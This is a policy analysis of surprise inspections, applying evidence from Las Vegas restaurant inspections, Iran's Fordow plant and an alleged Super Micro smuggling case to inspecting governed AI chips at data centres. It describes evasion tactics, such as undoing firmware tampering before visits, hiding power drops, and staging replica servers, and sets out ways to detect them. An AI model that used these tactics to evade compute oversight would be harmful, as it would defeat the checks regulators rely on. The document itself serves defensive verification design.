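Restaurant inspections in Las Vegas show how much a short warning helps. The inspections are unannounced, but an inspector who visits a casino or shopping mall often checks several restaurants there in a row. The first restaurant gets no warning, but inspections of the others start an average of 84 minutes after the inspector arrives, which gives them time to prepare if they hear about the visit.

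*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared different inspections of the same restaurant, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. When a restaurant was inspected before others, and so without warning, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and found 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly related to food poisoning. Inspections with a possible warning therefore missed about a quarter of the critical violations that a surprise inspection would have found.

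The difference was mostly in problems that staff could fix quickly. Surprise inspections found 26% more violations that a reminder could correct, such as staff not washing their hands. They found only 5% more problems that nobody could fix that day, such as bad plumbing or pests, a difference that Makofske regards as close to zero. This is good evidence that the warning caused the difference, since a tired or more lenient inspector would probably have missed both kinds.

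An earlier study, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), found a smaller effect in Los Angeles County. Across 9,545 inspections at shared sites, restaurants had 7.75% more violations on days when no other restaurant at the site was inspected. The data did not show which restaurant was inspected first on the other days, so the comparison group included some surprise inspections and the true effect is probably larger.

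Both studies measure the effect of a possible warning, since some restaurants may not have noticed the inspector. If every restaurant had been warned, they might have hidden more. The 84 minutes are close to the notice given in the two-hour plan, and some firmware tampering may be as quick to undo as a dirty counter is to clean. Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a shared site so that they can start at the same time. This would also suit a data centre campus with several buildings.

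Announced visits can still be useful for teaching. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2020) reports that citations for certain critical violations did not fall at restaurants that had no announced inspection, and concludes that announced inspections seem to help managers control food safety. This supports offering honest data centres some scheduled help, but it does not show that announced visits catch people who prepare for them.

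To measure the effect of surprise, a regulator would have to decide at random which sites receive a warning. Assigning the inspections themselves at random is not enough. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections that a regulator had assigned at random, which measures the effect of being inspected. In an experiment that Makofske describes, Indian factories that received extra environmental inspections were more likely to be cited for excess emissions, but the experiment varied how often inspectors came.

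### Fordow, January 2023

The change inspectors found at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is the closest known case to reversible tampering at an inspected site. In November 2022, Iran declared that it would connect two cascades (linked groups) of 166 centrifuges each to produce uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors confirmed that arrangement on 22 November, and three days later the International Atomic Energy Agency told Iran it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

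On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived without notice and found the two cascades connected in a substantially different way. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran then said it had made the change on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection earlier that day. The agency told Iran it should have declared the change beforehand. Iran's foreign ministry replied that nothing at the plant contradicted its November declaration, according to World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*.

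The two surprise visits were five days apart, so the undeclared operation could have run for at most five days before inspectors found it. If Iran had wanted to hide the change and had known the date of the second visit, it might have restored the declared connections in time. The IAEA notes that one of the cascades had modified pipework that made it easier to reconfigure. Fordow is evidence that surprise visits can find a reversible change, but nothing in the agency's account shows that Iran intended to restore the declared connections or was evading inspections.

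The date of the change is suggestive because an operator that expects no further visit for a while would make the change right after one. But the date is weak evidence on its own. If visits came every five days, one change in five would fall on the day of a visit by chance, and the date itself comes from Iran's own account.

The day after the discovery, inspectors took samples containing particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, according to *Iran has enriched uranium to nearly bomb grade, IAEA says* (Carey, 2023). Iran called this an "unintended fluctuation", and the agency was still discussing its origin with Iran in March. Iran agreed to 50% more inspections at Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*.

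Particles can remain after someone restores the pipework, so nuclear inspectors who arrive late may still find evidence of the change by taking samples. Governed chips would need tamper-resistant logs to provide similar evidence.

### The Super Micro allegations

In a 2026 US criminal case, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, which builds AI servers, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men had allegedly already shipped the real servers to China when they set out non-working replicas for the inspectors, complete with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

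These are allegations. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald reported an indictment but no verdict, and they do not say how much notice the site had. Staging replicas and rehearsing a false identity takes time, so if the allegations are true, the men either knew an inspection was coming or kept the replicas ready in case one came.

If the men needed a warning to stage the replicas, an unannounced visit would have found the servers missing. If the replicas were already in place, a surprise visit would have found the same display as a scheduled one. In that case, chip inspectors need a better examination. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, checking labels for signs of tampering, and checking company representatives' credentials against a list submitted in advance.

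The case also shows how a persistent violation can become hard to detect. An inspector who only reads serial numbers will not notice that a server has been smuggled out if a convincing replica has taken its place.

### Comparing announced and unannounced visits

An inspectorate can adapt the Las Vegas comparison by announcing a few extra visits a week ahead and comparing the results with those of unannounced visits to the same sites. It should select the two kinds of visit in separate random draws, so that sites can't use an announcement to predict the next unannounced visit.

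Tampering is probably too rare to compare directly between announced and unannounced visits, so inspectors would count minor faults instead. Some faults can be fixed quickly, such as an unlocked rack, a blocked camera or an outdated inventory entry, while others take longer, such as a damaged enclosure. If unannounced visits find more of the quickly fixed faults than announced visits do, and about as many of the slower ones, then operators are preparing for the announced visits and at least some of the unannounced ones surprise them.

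Comparing each site with itself is important. In Las Vegas, restaurants inspected first had 46% more penalty points on average than those inspected later, but more than half of that difference disappeared when Makofske compared each restaurant with its own record.

The comparison requires many visits. Suppose unannounced visits find five quick faults on average and announced ones find four, a difference similar to the one in Las Vegas. If ten sites each receive six unannounced and two announced visits a year, and faults occur independently, the inspectorate would need a little over two years for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If faults varied as much as violations did in Las Vegas, it would need about five years. With the same variation but 200 sites, it would need about three months.

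A difference of zero is harder to interpret. The operator may keep its site in good order every day, or it may know the dates of the unannounced visits and tidy up for those too. Distinguishing these cases requires an independent record of ordinary days, which Zou got from a satellite. If cameras and network recorders show many faults on ordinary days and hardly any when inspectors arrive, the operator probably knows when they are coming.

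### Looking for preparations before a visit

Random dates make it easier to spot an operator preparing for visits. The days before visits are a random sample of all days, so they should look like any other days if the operator has no advance warning. Inspectors can check this with records of power use, restarts, rack openings and chip movements.

The period to examine starts when anyone could first have learned the inspection date and ends when the operator received notice. If the inspectorate uses a new secret each week to draw its dates, a leak could give up to a week's warning. Activity after the notice shows only how the operator reacts to it.

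Suppose an ordinary site restarts a large batch of chips on 5% of days. Out of twelve visits, inspectors would expect fewer than one to come the day after such a restart. Four or more would do so by chance in only about one in 450 sets of twelve visits. That would justify an investigation, though not a penalty, because data centres may also restart machines for scheduled updates. Inspectors can rule out some of these innocent explanations by comparing the day before each visit with other days at the same point in the week or month.

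Power readings can help show whether an operator expected a visit, if it restores many chips at once. If 2,000 of a site's 10,000 chips stop work for a firmware reload, the site's chips could draw as much as 20% less power. The operator could hide the drop by restoring a few chips at a time, but it would need an earlier warning. Readings should come from the inspectorate's own meter or the electricity company, since an operator that prepares for visits may also edit its maintenance log.

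Gaps in the records should be tested the same way. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether US pollution monitors tended to stop working on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. The test was applied to more than 1,300 monitors and flagged clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas. A chip inspectorate could check whether cameras fail, recorders lose data or site operators refuse entry more often when inspection dates may have leaked.

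Testing many sites will produce some false alarms. With 200 honest sites and three kinds of activity at each, a threshold of one in 450 would flag about 1.3 cases by chance. The inspectorate should decide in advance which signals to test, because a search through enough records will always find something odd. It should then confirm any suspicion with later visits.

### Telling a leak from a guess

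An operator that guesses inspection dates prepares whenever a visit looks likely, even if no one comes, while an operator with leaked dates prepares only for the real visits. Inspectors can counter guessing by improving the random draw so that dates are harder to predict, but if dates are leaking, they need to find the source.

Decoys can help find the source of a leak. The inspectorate could occasionally book travel for a visit it does not intend to make, or give one office a false date. If the site prepares for the false date, the leak probably came through that booking or office. The inspectorate should record each decoy with its auditors beforehand, so that nobody later mistakes it for a cancelled visit.

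| What the records show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Preparations before real visits, but not before other likely dates | Leaked dates |
| Preparations before likely dates, whether or not inspectors come | Guessing from a pattern |
| Preparations before a decoy visit | A leak from the office or booking that held the false date |
| Unusual activity soon after visits | The operator expects a quiet period |

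None of these patterns proves tampering. An honest operator might use a leaked date to tidy its racks or call in extra staff. But the leak would be just as useful to a dishonest one, so the inspectorate has to stop it either way.

### Auditing the draw and trying to predict it

Auditors who recompute the draws should also look for patterns in delays and cancellations, such as teams regularly postponing visits that fall on a holiday.

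A simple way to look for other patterns is to pay someone to predict the visits. The forecaster would get only information an operator could have, such as past visit dates and inspectors' movements, and would name 36 days in the coming year. With an average of six visits a year, a forecaster guessing at random would be expected to get 0.6 days right, and would get three or more right only about 2% of the time. A forecaster who does that well has probably found a pattern, which the inspectorate can then remove.

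### Placing test chips by agreement

Inspectors also need to know whether they would recognise tampering if they arrived in time. With the operator's agreement, the inspectorate could place chips with known, harmless tampering among the others and see whether its teams find them. A third party should hold a sealed record of each test chip, so an operator cannot pass off real tampering as a test.

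If a visit examines only 20 of 10,000 chips, a single test chip would almost never be among them, so the office that draws the sample must include it without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors then find 20 out of 20 test chips, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that they recognise at least 86% of chips tampered with in the same way as the test chips. The result does not show whether they would recognise a technique that the inspectorate has not thought of.

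Test chips can also measure whether visits come as a surprise. A small team would play the operator, with access to the site but no information from the inspectorate. It would have to keep its test chips tampered at least 90% of the time and try to restore them before each visit. By luck alone, it would have clean chips at four or more of twelve visits only about 3% of the time. If it did better than luck would explain, a real operator could too.

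The agreement should let the team use any warning that the operator's staff receive, including gossip. The team still cannot do everything a state could, such as bribing an inspector or reading the inspectorate's email, so its failure to predict visits is weaker evidence than its success.

### Why clean visits may prove little

A long run of clean visits may not mean that the system works. Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections. Inspectors there looked in the wrong place, while chip inspectors might come at the wrong time, but in both cases they can keep finding nothing while a violation continues.

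Suppose inspectors initially see a 10% chance that an operator is tampering on and off. A surprise visit has a one-in-three chance of catching such an operator, because its chips are clean much of the time, and a visit it knows about in advance never catches it. The table shows how likely tampering still is after a run of clean visits, depending on the chance that a tampering operator knows the visit dates.

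| Clean visits in a row | No chance that it knows the dates | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 24 | nearly 0% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

If the operator certainly doesn't know the dates in advance, twelve clean visits are strong evidence of compliance. But if there is a 20% chance that a tampering operator knows the dates, the probability of tampering never falls below about 2.2%, however many clean visits follow. Almost all of that remaining probability comes from the case where the operator knows the dates and so passes every visit.

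At that point, testing for leaks is more useful than another visit. If a test would expose four in five operators that tamper and know the dates, a site that passes it after the same run of clean visits has only about a 0.4% chance of being one that tampers. But the test has to look for something that such an operator cannot easily avoid. If the operator can restore its chips silently in a few minutes, the records before a visit may look normal even when the dates have leaked.
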